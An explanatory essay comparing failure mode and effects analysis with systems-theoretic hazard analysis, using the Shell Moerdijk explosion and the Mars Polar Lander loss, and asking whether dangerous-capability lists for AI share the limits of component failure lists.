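# Component failure enumeration and systems-theoretic hazard analysis as models for AI risk lists

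## Failures, hazards and losses, and the question about AI risk lists

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before they build it. They have two main approaches. One is to list how each part of the system can fail, and the best-known method for this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The other is to start from the harm and ask how the system as a whole could lose control over its own safety. The leading method for this is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of work that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in the 2000s. Advocates of STPA argue that a list of component failures leaves out many modern accidents, because no component fails in them.

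Companies that build advanced AI systems also work from lists. They test new systems for a handful of abilities they consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If lists have proved inadequate in aerospace and chemical engineering, they may be inadequate for AI too. Judging that criticism requires distinguishing between failures, hazards and losses, which engineers treat as separate concepts but people often conflate in everyday speech.

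### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. In their handbook for STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) include death, injury, property damage, pollution, leaked information, mission failure and loss of reputation. Managers, customers or governments decide which losses to list before the analysis begins, and the engineering does not determine their choice.

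A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to show why engineers want this intermediate concept. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's designers can't reliably control. They can control whether the material gets out, so they treat the release as the hazard and the deaths as the loss, and direct their work at the hazard. The release is still a hazard if the wind carries the material away from the city and nobody dies.

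A hazard also has to be a state that the system should never be in. Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation is a hazard, but "aircraft in flight" is not, although no mid-air collision can happen without it. A hazard must also describe the whole system rather than one part, and Leveson and Thomas give "brake failure" as an example of a common mistake. Brake failure is one possible cause of a hazard, which is a car being too close to whatever is in front of it. That hazard has many other causes, including a wet road and a driver looking at a phone, and an analyst who starts by listing brake failure is likely to overlook causes like the phone.

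### Failures, and why reliability is not safety

In engineering, a failure is the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. Leveson points out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that the requirements define the intended function, so a part that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the result. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they worked as designed. If nobody has specified or even assumed any requirements, nothing can count as a failure.

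A failure mode is a way in which a component can stop meeting its specification. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), for years the standard guide to FMEA, uses the term for the observable form of a failure, as distinct from its underlying cause. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a manual from a US defence information centre, gives the example of a transistor. A crack in its silicon chip may leave an open circuit between two of its terminals. The open circuit is the failure mode, and the crack is the mechanism behind it. For one common type of transistor, the manual lists three failure modes, whose shares of observed failures add up to 100 per cent. Engineers can therefore come close to a complete list of failure modes for a single well-understood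 part.

Current usage is looser. Lindsey (2024), in *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses "failure mode" for any "undesired outcome" within a system or operation. An analyst who read that wording literally could record some accidents that the strict definition excludes, so criticism of FMEA applies more strongly to the strict version than to the full range of what engineers now call FMEA.

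Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses, and is judged against a list of unacceptable outcomes rather than the specification. Neither property guarantees the other.

Leveson and Thomas describe how reliable equipment caused a loss on Washington State's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, as intended. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks. The loss was an interruption to a transport service, not an injury, so calling the arrangement unsafe relies on the broad meaning of "loss".

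An old gas water heater shows the reverse case, a system that is unreliable but safe. A sensor in the pilot flame produces the small current that holds the gas valve open. When the sensor wears out, the valve shuts, and the household has no hot water until someone replaces the sensor. The designers made sure that this failure would leave the gas off, which engineers call a fail-safe design. People can also be unreliable but safe. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson points to operators who prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not suit the circumstances.

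The boundary between the two properties depends on which outcomes are listed as losses. A hotel might well count a day without hot water as a loss, and the worn-out sensor would then be a safety problem too. But the two properties remain distinct, because improving one can worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but the higher pressure inside can make a rupture more harmful.

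Like Leveson, IEEE, the professional society for electrical engineers, distinguishes reliability from safety. It describes reliability as whether a system performs its intended function and safety as whether it causes unintended harm. But Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, complained that reliability engineers often treat the words as synonyms, which is right only in special cases.

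### Two questions and their history

An engineer working from the bottom up asks how each part can fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. An engineer working from the top down starts with what must never happen, asks what prevents it, and traces the answer down to parts, people and instructions. For the anti-theft device, the bottom-up engineer would think of a device that doesn't trigger when a thief tows the car, or one that triggers when the car is standing still, neither of which has anything to do with the ferries. The top-down engineer would ask what could leave a car stranded where it blocks others, and might then think of a moving deck, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

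The bottom-up tradition grew out of military hardware. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, tell how the first ten of Germany's V-1 missiles in the Second World War all blew up on the launching pad or came down too soon, in spite of the effort that had gone into high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician whom the builders called in, found the reason. If a system works only when all *n* of its parts work, and the parts fail independently of one another, its reliability is the product of theirs:

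$$R_{\text{system}} = R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_n$$

A hundred parts that each work 99 times in 100 make a system that works only about 37 times in 100, since 0.99 to the hundredth power is roughly 0.37. The formula gave engineers a strong reason to study individual parts and their failures. After the war, the unreliability of vacuum tubes, a core component of early electronics, spurred this work. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* gives the 1957 AGREE report a founding role.

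FMEA dates from the same period, though accounts of its origin differ. The US military had a written procedure in 1949. The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA, but NASA did not exist until 1958, so the military claim seems stronger. The Department of Defense's 1980 version of the standard "does not apply to software", a restriction that matters for anything that runs on computers.

Top-down thinking is older than STPA. In her white paper, Leveson traces it to the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet entering service. One silo was lost because its designers had planned the missile elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that a crew might need to lower one. The Air Force issued a specification for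 system safety in 1962, and by 1969 the Department of Defense required a system safety programme for everything it bought.

Leveson (2004) later proposed STAMP in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*. In this model, losses come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour. STPA is the hazard analysis based on it. STAMP keeps component failures among the causes of loss and adds others, such as mistaken requirements, confused operators and poor management. Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that the new approach extends the old assumptions and does not discard them. Both traditions treat failures as causes of accidents, but they differ on whether a list of failures is enough.

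Leveson says that it is not enough because safety is an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to the whole system and depends on how its parts interact. Weight is not emergent, because an engineer can weigh the pieces of an aircraft separately and add up the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this kind of piecemeal analysis works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the system, and do not influence one another through feedback loops, and when the analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. The simpler electromechanical machines of the past came close enough to meeting these conditions, but Leveson and Thomas argue that systems full of software often do not.

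### The question about AI lists

A dangerous-capability list is a fixed set of AI abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, that a developer or regulator tests for. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a policy built around one. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, state which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a system reaches a capability threshold, the level of a listed ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. A list gives testers specific questions they can settle by experiment, such as whether a system helps a novice through the steps of growing a pathogen, whereas no experiment can settle whether a system is dangerous. A company that writes its list before testing will also find it harder to explain away an awkward result, and outsiders can hold it to that list.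 Testing takes money and expert time, so developers have reason to spend both on the abilities that could do the most damage.

The systems in question are generally capable, meaning they can do many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not plan for. Generality is a matter of degree. A thermostat has none, while a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, has a good deal: the same model can draft a contract, repair a computer program and answer questions about chemistry. Generality makes the engineers' term "failure" hard to apply, because a failure is a departure from requirements and nobody has written requirements for much of what a general system can do.

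Researchers have already tried to apply the engineers' methods to AI. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners working on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and concluded that both FMEA and STPA could give that work a useful structure. The interviews dealt with the methods as tools, which is separate from the question about lists. If engineers found that listing component failures misses some accidents, does it follow that listing dangerous capabilities misses some AI risks?

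A longer list can fix an ordinary gap, but the engineers' complaint is about hazards that even a longer list of component failures would leave out. An analyst could add any number of failure modes for the anti-theft device without including the stranded ferries, because the device did not fail. The complaint applies fully to AI risk lists only if there are AI risks that no capability list could name, however long it was.

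Arguing from failures to capabilities is arguing by analogy, and both sides of the analogy need testing. On the engineering side, individual accidents show that failure lists miss something, but it is harder to establish how much they miss and how much of that STPA catches. Leveson herself wrote in 2026 that there were very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, the method chemical engineers commonly use.

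AI capability lists and component failure lists may not be closely analogous. A model that gives competent help with a nerve agent is working well, so a developer who tests for that ability is already looking for harm without malfunction, which failure lists cover poorly. The ability also belongs to the model as a whole rather than to one component. The engineers' criticism of failure lists may therefore not apply to capability lists. But capability lists may be open to a worse criticism, because an engineer compiling failure modes can at least work through a list of parts, and nobody has an equivalent list for what a general system can do.

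## How failure mode and effects analysis works

In a simple automatic braking system, a radar sensor at the front of the car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. A small computer, called the controller, uses those readings to calculate whether a collision is likely. If so, it warns the driver, and if the driver does nothing, it signals the brake to stop the car. The driver can also press the pedal at any time, which works the same brake through the same hydraulic line. Real systems are more elaborate. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analyses one that also has a camera, an engine controller and sensors for the car's own speed and steering.

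### Filling in the worksheet

An FMEA is mostly a table, called a worksheet, that a team of engineers fills in line by line. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) notes that one worksheet can have hundreds of lines.

The team first divides the system into parts. For the imaginary car, these are the sensor, the controller, the brake and the driver. The sensor's maker would divide the sensor further, into an antenna, a circuit board and a connector. Analyses at different levels connect because, as Sulaman and colleagues explain, the effect of a failure at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above. For example, the sensor's maker lists a corroded contact as a failure mode of the connector, with the effect that the sensor sends nothing. The team working on the whole car then lists "sensor sends nothing" as a failure mode of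 the sensor.

Next, the team writes down each part's function. The sensor must report distance and closing speed, and the controller must order braking when and only when a collision is near. The brake must slow the car on command, and the driver must brake when warned. The Department of Defense standard of 1980 also requires the contractor to define failure in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits. For the brake, the limit might be a minimum deceleration that it must reach within a set fraction of a second.

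The team then asks how each part could fail to perform its function properly, what would cause the failure, and what effects it would have. For hardware, much of this is already documented. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a Finnish report on nuclear plant control systems, Teikari (2014) names operating experience and manufacturers' instructions as the usual sources. According to SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), analysts should derive a component's failure modes from its type, such as valve, relay or pump. Teams fill the gaps by brainstorming.

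Engineers can work out the effects of a fault by reasoning or by simulation. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) used simulation to study an electric bicycle. It switched faults on and off in a computer model of the bicycle and compared the resulting speed with the desired speed.

### Scores and the risk priority number

The team gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, from something nobody would notice (1) to a threat to life (10). Occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection measures how hard the failure is to catch in advance, so a 10 means the planned tests and inspections would almost certainly miss it. Sulaman et al. and Rismani et al. both print the detection scale backwards, so in their versions better inspection would make a failure look more dangerous.

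The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN):

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest-scoring failure modes. Here are five lines for the imaginary car, with invented scores.

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
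|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Does not respond to a warning | Looking at a phone | Controller brakes, later and harder than the driver would have | 6 | 7 | 8 | 336 |
| Controller | Orders hard braking on an empty road | Software defect | A following car may hit this one from behind | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Sensor | Sends no reading | Water in the connector | No warning and no automatic braking, so the driver must notice the danger unaided | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
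| Brake | Releases too slowly | Sticking piston | Pads wear out early | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Brake | Applies no force | Burst hydraulic line | Neither the controller nor the driver can stop the car | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The driver's lapse ranks highest because it is common and no factory inspection will find it. The silent sensor scores only 7 for severity because the driver can still see the car ahead and brake. Nothing compensates for a burst hydraulic line, so the line is what the Department of Defense calls a single failure point, a part that has no backup and whose failure makes the system fail.

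The last step is to choose remedies. A sealed connector would lower the sensor's occurrence score, and tougher software tests would lower the controller's detection score. Severity is harder to reduce. Barsalou points out that neither prevention nor inspection makes a failure's effect milder, and that lowering the severity score requires a change of concept. For the brake, that could mean adding a second hydraulic line, so that one burst leaves the car with half its braking force. The team then scores the failure mode again and decides whether the result is good enough.

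### What is wrong with the number

In the table, a total loss of braking scores 40, which ranks it below worn brake pads at 64. A team that followed this ranking and could afford only one repair would fix the sticking piston that wears the pads.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, attributes results like this to multiplying ordinal scores, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication has a clear meaning only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight. The steps between occurrence scores can be very uneven. On the five-point scale that Sulaman and colleagues used, a score of 1 stands for a probability of 0.01 per cent and a score of 5 for 50 per cent, so a fivefold difference in score represents a 5,000-fold difference in probability.

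Only the order of the scores matters, so a committee could relabel the worst severity as 20 instead of 10 without changing any judgement about the car. The burst line would then score 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 and rank above the sticking piston. Such relabelling can change the ranking of two failures unless one is at least as bad as the other on all three scales, in which case the ranking is clear without multiplication.

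The product also gives very different problems the same number. Wheeler counts 1,000 possible combinations of scores but only 120 possible RPNs, some of which cover as many as 24 combinations. In his example, a hazardous defect that strikes one vehicle in three without warning, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching before production, gets 360. An equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch also gets 360.

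Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to the detection score in particular, because easier detection can sharply lower the RPN without reducing the hazard. The objection is somewhat weaker for factory tests, since a car that fails one never reaches a driver. It is stronger where detection comes too late to help, as when a dashboard light comes on after the brake line has burst.

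People who use the method know about these defects. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from an international group of specialists in proton therapy and similar cancer treatments, ranks risks by RPN but includes an appendix on why the RPN is unreliable for ranking. Wheeler suggests reading the three scores as the digits of a code instead of multiplying them, with severity first, so that the other two scores only break ties. A reader of his column replied that this would rank a failure coded 811 above one coded 799, which is hard to defend if the second is nearly as severe and far more common.

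### Action priorities

The car industry has now largely abandoned the RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), which writes quality manuals for North American carmakers and their suppliers, suggested in the fourth edition of its FMEA manual that the number should not be the main means of assessing risk (AIAG, 2008). Its German counterpart, the VDA, had a different manual, so suppliers with customers in both markets had to prepare separate FMEAs. The two bodies published a joint handbook in 2019, and AIAG (2019) announced that "action priority" tables would replace the RPN.

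An action priority is a rating of high, medium or low that the team looks up in a table covering all 1,000 combinations of scores. Gray (2019), an AIAG director, explains in the presentation *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* that the table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to Barsalou, the team must respond to a high rating by acting or recording why the present controls are enough. It should do one or the other for a medium rating, and neither is required for a low rating.

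For the imaginary car, this changes the order at the top. The controller's needless braking rates high, while the driver's lapse and the silent sensor rate medium, although the driver's RPN is much larger than the controller's. Both brake failures rate low, so the total loss of braking now ranks level with the worn pads instead of below them, and the team may leave both alone. That is defensible for a failure that is very rare and almost always caught. Older practice was stricter. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (2020) reports that teams once had to give attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, so a team that went by RPN alone was leaving out part of the method.

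Barsalou compared RPN and action priority on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores, with every score equally common. About 51 per cent reached an RPN of 100, a cut-off that some companies use, and 32 per cent had a high action priority. High and medium priorities together made up about 53 per cent, so a company saves work only if it ignores the medium ratings. Real scores are not spread so evenly, so the saving in practice could be quite different.

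The new tables improve on the meaningless multiplication by replacing it with a committee's judgement about each combination. But any ranking covers only the failures the team has put on the worksheet.

### What the method assumes

FMEA is what Rismani and colleagues call a "divide and conquer" approach, so it works only where engineers can study the parts separately. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, give the example of a conveyor whose drive belt wears for lack of maintenance, slips, and stops the line abruptly. An analyst can follow that chain from start to finish. Their contrasting example is a power grid whose substations are meant to run independently. When one shuts down, its load moves to its neighbours, which overload and fail in turn. An analyst who assumed the substations were separate, as designed, would have no reason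 to trace the blackout.

The method also needs a specified function for each part, which is easy to supply for the brake and harder for the driver. "Brake when warned" is incomplete because nobody has set limits for how quickly an ordinary driver must react, or said what the driver should do if the warning is usually false.

Finally, FMEA considers causes one at a time, which Sulaman and colleagues call a general limitation of the method. In the table, the driver's lapse gets a 6 because the automatic system will step in, and the sensor's silence gets a 7 because the driver will. Each score assumes the other part works. If the sensor goes silent while the driver is looking at a phone, the car will crash, but the table has no row for that combination.

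Adding such lines soon becomes impractical, because a worksheet with 200 failure modes has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. Engineers who need combinations usually turn to fault tree analysis, which starts from one unwanted event and works down to the sets of failures that would produce it. In Teikari's example, a water supply has two pumps, and either is enough alone. Each pump can fail for four reasons, so 16 pairs of causes cut off the water. Fault tree analysis covers much of what FMEA leaves out about combinations, but the events it combines are still mostly failures.

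All three assumptions hold fairly well for brake lines, relays, pumps and other familiar hardware. Such parts have drawings and limits, and engineers have watched thousands of them wear out. Companies can also reuse lessons from earlier products, and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) recommends starting each new project from a "baseline" FMEA that contains them. Shefa and Topcu suggest that the method stays popular because people understand it, it has established standards, and it suits analyzing failures in single components and functions. Even Wheeler, who calls the RPN "utter and complete nonsense", sees a case for FMEA at the design stage, when a team has no production data and may have overlooked something.

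Failure mode and effects analysis has to be done early in the design process to be useful. The Department of Defense wrote in its standard that the greatest criticism of the method was how little it had improved designs, and blamed analyses that came too late or were done without contact with the designers. When a new system has no history of failures, the search for failure modes and their causes becomes speculative, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of recent work.

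### Widening the meaning of "failure"

Defenders of FMEA can reply that this description is out of date. The 1980 standard excluded software, but SAE's 2001 guide covers it, along with manufacturing processes and the interfaces between parts. The guide also describes functional FMEA, in which the analyst asks how a function could go wrong before anyone has chosen the hardware to perform it. Software FMEA similarly considers how functions go wrong. Sulaman and colleagues observe that software components often behave incorrectly rather than fail in the traditional sense, and one of the failure modes in their study is false activation of the brake. The controller's line in the table also describes incorrect behavior, since nothing in the controller has broken.

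FMEA can deal with more than broken parts. A team that treats wrong behaviour as failure will find many hazards that a list of broken parts would miss, but scoring becomes harder. Teikari notes that software is deterministic and that engineers would fix any defect they knew of, so unlike a valve, software has no failure rate to look up. Sulaman and colleagues count a component's complexity toward its occurrence score. Complexity is a reasonable guide to where defects may lie, but it does not measure how often they will matter.

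The wider versions also require the analyst to know in advance what correct behaviour is. Sulaman and colleagues have the analyst interpret the requirements before looking for failure modes, and SAE likewise puts an analysis of functional requirements before the FMEA. Ready-made prompts do not remove this need. Teikari lists some from a software version of HAZOP, the chemical engineers' method, including the question of what happens if a function runs when its trigger conditions are not satisfied. An analyst can answer that question about the braking controller only if somebody has specified the trigger conditions correctly. Simulation has a similar limit. In the electric bicycle study, two of the researchers first wrote down 15 faults, of which the evaluation used 13, and the model could work out the effects only of faults that someone had entered.

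Suppose the braking controller's detailed specification requires it to ignore stationary objects at motorway speed, because road signs and bridges would otherwise trigger braking. If a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, the controller ignores it as specified, and no part has failed, even in the wider sense. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that failures on ships may similarly emerge from interactions between subsystems that are each working correctly. An analyst who started from the short description of the controller's function, to order braking when a collision is near, might well notice the conflict with the specification, but one who started from the specification would have no failure to record.

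## Accidents in which every part worked as designed

The lorry that the braking controller ignores is an invented case, but chemical plants and spacecraft have suffered real losses of this kind. They are possible because safety is an emergent property, which depends on how the parts interact. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson gives the example of fire, which occurs only when a source of ignition, something that burns, and oxygen come together. Similarly, she writes, a valve may be unsafe only when it interacts with other equipment in a particular way. Testing that valve alone in a workshop would not reveal the danger, which depends on what the valve is connected to and what is happening there when it closes.

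### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 a valve of this sort helped to destroy a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The unit had two reactors filled with pellets of a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Shell had stopped the unit in late May to replace the pellets, and that evening the operators were warming it up by circulating nitrogen gas and a hot liquid, ethylbenzene. According to the Dutch Safety Board's report on the accident, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), Shell regarded ethylbenzene as inert in this process. A 1977 test had found no reaction with the catalyst then in use.

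The liquid was supposed to trickle evenly over the pellets and keep them wet. But the nitrogen that helped spread it was flowing at about half the rate the designers had calculated, and the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor became unsteady once heating began, shortly before nine o'clock. Some of the pellets stayed dry. At about 90°C the ethylbenzene started to react with barium chromate in the catalyst and give off heat. The liquid carried this heat away where there was plenty of it, but in the dry zones the heat built up into hotspots, which nobody saw because the reactors had too few temperature sensors. At about half past nine the panel operator, who thought the unit was warming too slowly, added more heat. When the hotspots reached roughly 180°C, the ethylbenzene also began to react with copper oxide, which produced gas.

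The gas should have gone to the flare, a burner that disposes of surplus gas. But at 22:16 the liquid in a vessel between the second reactor and the flare rose too high, and an automatic protection system closed the path to the flare. This kept flammable liquid out of the flare, as intended, but it also trapped the gas. By 22:45 the pressure had slowly risen to 7.8 bar. Then the reactions ran away, producing heat that sped them up further, and the relief valves could not let the gas out fast enough. The first high-pressure alarm sounded 23 seconds before the reactor burst. Another vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Two contractors suffered bruises and second-degree burns, and debris landed 800 metres away.

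Leveson concludes that "no physical controls failed" until the vessels gave way. The designers had two sensible requirements, to keep liquid out of the flare and to let gas into it. The equipment could not meet both when the vessel was too full and the reactor was producing gas.

### How far it is true that nothing failed

Leveson's conclusion is about the equipment, and it is less clear whether everything else worked as designed. The designers had calculated that the unit needed 475 kilograms of nitrogen an hour, but it was getting about 240. The operators were not disobeying any instruction, because the required rate had never been included in the work instructions. That rate was also too low. Shell calculated after the accident that proper wetting needed about 1,700 kilograms an hour, so even a unit running exactly to its design might have had dry zones.

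The closed flare link is harder to reconcile with the claim that every part worked as designed. The liquid soon dropped back below the limit, but the link stayed shut. It had already closed once that evening and been reopened. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid says in its main account that the panel operator had to reopen it again and did not. Leveson, using the same investigation, says the control system did not perform a reset, which the investigators could not explain, and suggests examining the software closely. On either account, something that should have happened did not, and a broad definition of failure would include it.

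An FMEA team could therefore have listed "operator does not reopen the flare link" as a failure mode. To score its severity, though, the team would have needed to know what the trapped gas could do. Shell's staff believed that warming the unit with ethylbenzene was harmless, so they would probably have given this failure mode a low score.

Four years earlier, a component failure had helped to prevent the same accident at a sister plant in Nanhai, China. A runaway during heating took the temperature above 685°C, but nothing exploded, partly because the central pump failed and cut off the supply of ethylbenzene. The flare link was also opened in time, and the staff could feed in nitrogen to cool the reactors. FMEA teams try to make pump failures like this one rarer.

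### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, probably because of a few lines of software. The lander was meant to descend by parachute and then on engines, which had to stop when it reached the ground. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs detected touchdown, but tests showed that the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted a signal as genuine if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The likely result, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, was that the engines shut down at 40 metres, when the software began to use the sensor data, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

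The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account is a reconstruction. But the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, found "little doubt" about the probable cause. An official told the reporter William Harwood that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us."

The engineers knew about the false signal and required the software to ignore it, but the requirement did not describe the signal, and the programmers did not allow for it properly. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that brief signals would do no harm. A full test of the landing gear before launch could have revealed the problem. But Thomas Young, who led an independent review for NASA, said in remarks reported by Spaceflight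 Now that the sensors had been wired wrongly for that test and gave no signal.

### Why interactions outgrow lists

Suppose a system has 20 parts, and each can depart from normal in three ways. A list of single deviations has 60 entries. The number of combinations involving *k* different parts is

$$N_k = \binom{20}{k} \times 3^k$$

where the first term is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of 20, and the second is the number of ways those parts can deviate together. There are 190 pairs of parts with nine combinations each, which makes 1,710. There are 1,140 sets of three parts with 27 combinations each, which makes 30,780. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each entry, the single deviations would take ten hours, the pairs about seven weeks of full-time work, and the triples about two and a half years. Combinations of every size come to 4<sup>20</sup> − 1, or about 1.1 trillion.

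Analyzing many of these entries would waste time, because most parts of a large system have little to do with one another. The count is also too low in some ways, because it leaves out the order and timing of events and covers only deviations. The protection system at Moerdijk was working as designed when it closed the flare link. To catch that, an analyst would have to include normal states in the combinations as well, for every phase of operation.

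Since nobody can check everything, analysts leave out whatever they believe is harmless. At Moerdijk, that belief was a bigger problem than the number of combinations. The reaction involved only one pair of substances, ethylbenzene and the catalyst, and Shell had studied reactive hazards at the plant in 2010 and 2011. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid found that the study's method could not deal with complex substances such as catalysts, so the analysts relied on assumptions and never asked whether the two would react. Yet the safety data sheet for ethylbenzene warned of violent reactions with strong oxidisers, and the catalyst contained one. Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, later told a meeting that the company's experiments had not covered the reaction because it considered ethylbenzene inert. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society, one lesson Shell drew was that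 design teams must let outsiders help review their experiments.

### Perrow and Leveson on whether such accidents are avoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some accidents of this kind cannot be avoided. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he blamed a combination of two features. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow as they happen. Tight coupling means one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because the system's structure will eventually produce them, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

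Much of Perrow's account fits the Moerdijk accident. Leveson notes that the controls were linked, so that changing the temperature of a liquid flow also changed its volume, and the level in one reactor's vessel affected the flow to the other reactor. A safety device trapped the gas, and the operators had 23 seconds to respond after the pressure alarm. But Perrow describes accidents that start with failures, usually small ones, that combine in unexpected ways, while Leveson holds that an accident need not involve any failure.

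Leveson rejects the idea that such accidents are unavoidable. Her accident model, STAMP, treats them as failures of control, which engineers and managers can design against. Most of the controls she finds missing at Moerdijk are ordinary, such as more temperature sensors, larger relief valves, an emergency stop button and control software that could help during a restart. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid likewise concluded that Shell could have foreseen the reaction by doing a basic test.

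Shell's first plant at Moerdijk used reactors that kept the pellets fully covered in liquid, so they could not dry out. The company later switched to the trickling design, partly because it could run at much lower pressure and temperature, which was safer. The dry zones therefore resulted from a design choice, as Leveson would expect, but the change that introduced them also improved safety, as Perrow might have predicted.

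Both views can be partly right. Every accident might have been preventable even if some accident was bound to happen somewhere, because no industry takes every precaution in every plant. Looking back at one explosion can only support the claim about preventability. Aviation is better evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Perrow. The safety record of airliners improved about fivefold between the 1980s and the early 2010s, even as their cockpits gained more interacting software. Accidents did not stop, but complexity clearly does not determine how many happen, so better hazard analysis could prevent some of them.

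### Could an interaction be one more failure mode?

A defender of FMEA could say that design faults caused these accidents, and that a worksheet can list design faults. One row could read "flare link closes while the reactor is producing gas", with a burst reactor as the effect. Another could read "touchdown sensor gives a signal when the legs unfold". If a worksheet can list interactions as failure modes, the dispute between the methods may be only about words.

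The defender is right that a worksheet can include an unsafe interaction once someone knows about it. The practical question is which method would lead an analyst to it before the accident. An FMEA analyst starts from a part's function, and the protection system's function was to close the flare link when the liquid rose too high. The obvious failure mode is that the system fails to close it. A team worried about that might add a second valve, which would not have solved the problem of the trapped gas.

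A thorough team would also consider the link closing when it should not, and then have to ask where the gas would go. That comes close to the real accident. But the designers had assumed that a runaway was impossible in normal production and had not provided relief for one, so the team would probably have concluded that the relief valves could cope.

Shell's own studies went wrong in a similar way. Its 1997 design review worked through failure scenarios for normal production and for the step that prepares the catalyst, but not for the heating that comes before both. Shell knew that hotspots could form in the two phases it reviewed. It later drew up ten accident scenarios for the whole plant, none of which was a reactor explosion. This is evidence that these studies missed the hazard, but weaker evidence that a top-down method would have found it, because analysts who started from "the reactor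 must not explode" could also have accepted that ethylbenzene was inert.

Mars Polar Lander complicates the case against failure lists, because one such list included the problem. After NASA lost a companion spacecraft in September 1999, a team of more than 50 experts prepared a fault tree for the upcoming landing. The JPL Special Review Board reports that the tree included a premature touchdown signal. The experts read the builder's description of the software and its testing and concluded that the danger had been dealt with, but the description of the software was wrong.

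### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use the word "emergent" in two senses, and only the second would make such accidents impossible to predict even in principle. A property is weakly emergent if someone who knew everything about the parts and their interactions could predict it, even if people often miss it in practice. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and a simulation of individual drivers will reproduce this. A property is strongly emergent if even complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions would not be enough to predict it. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent, and others doubt that anything is.

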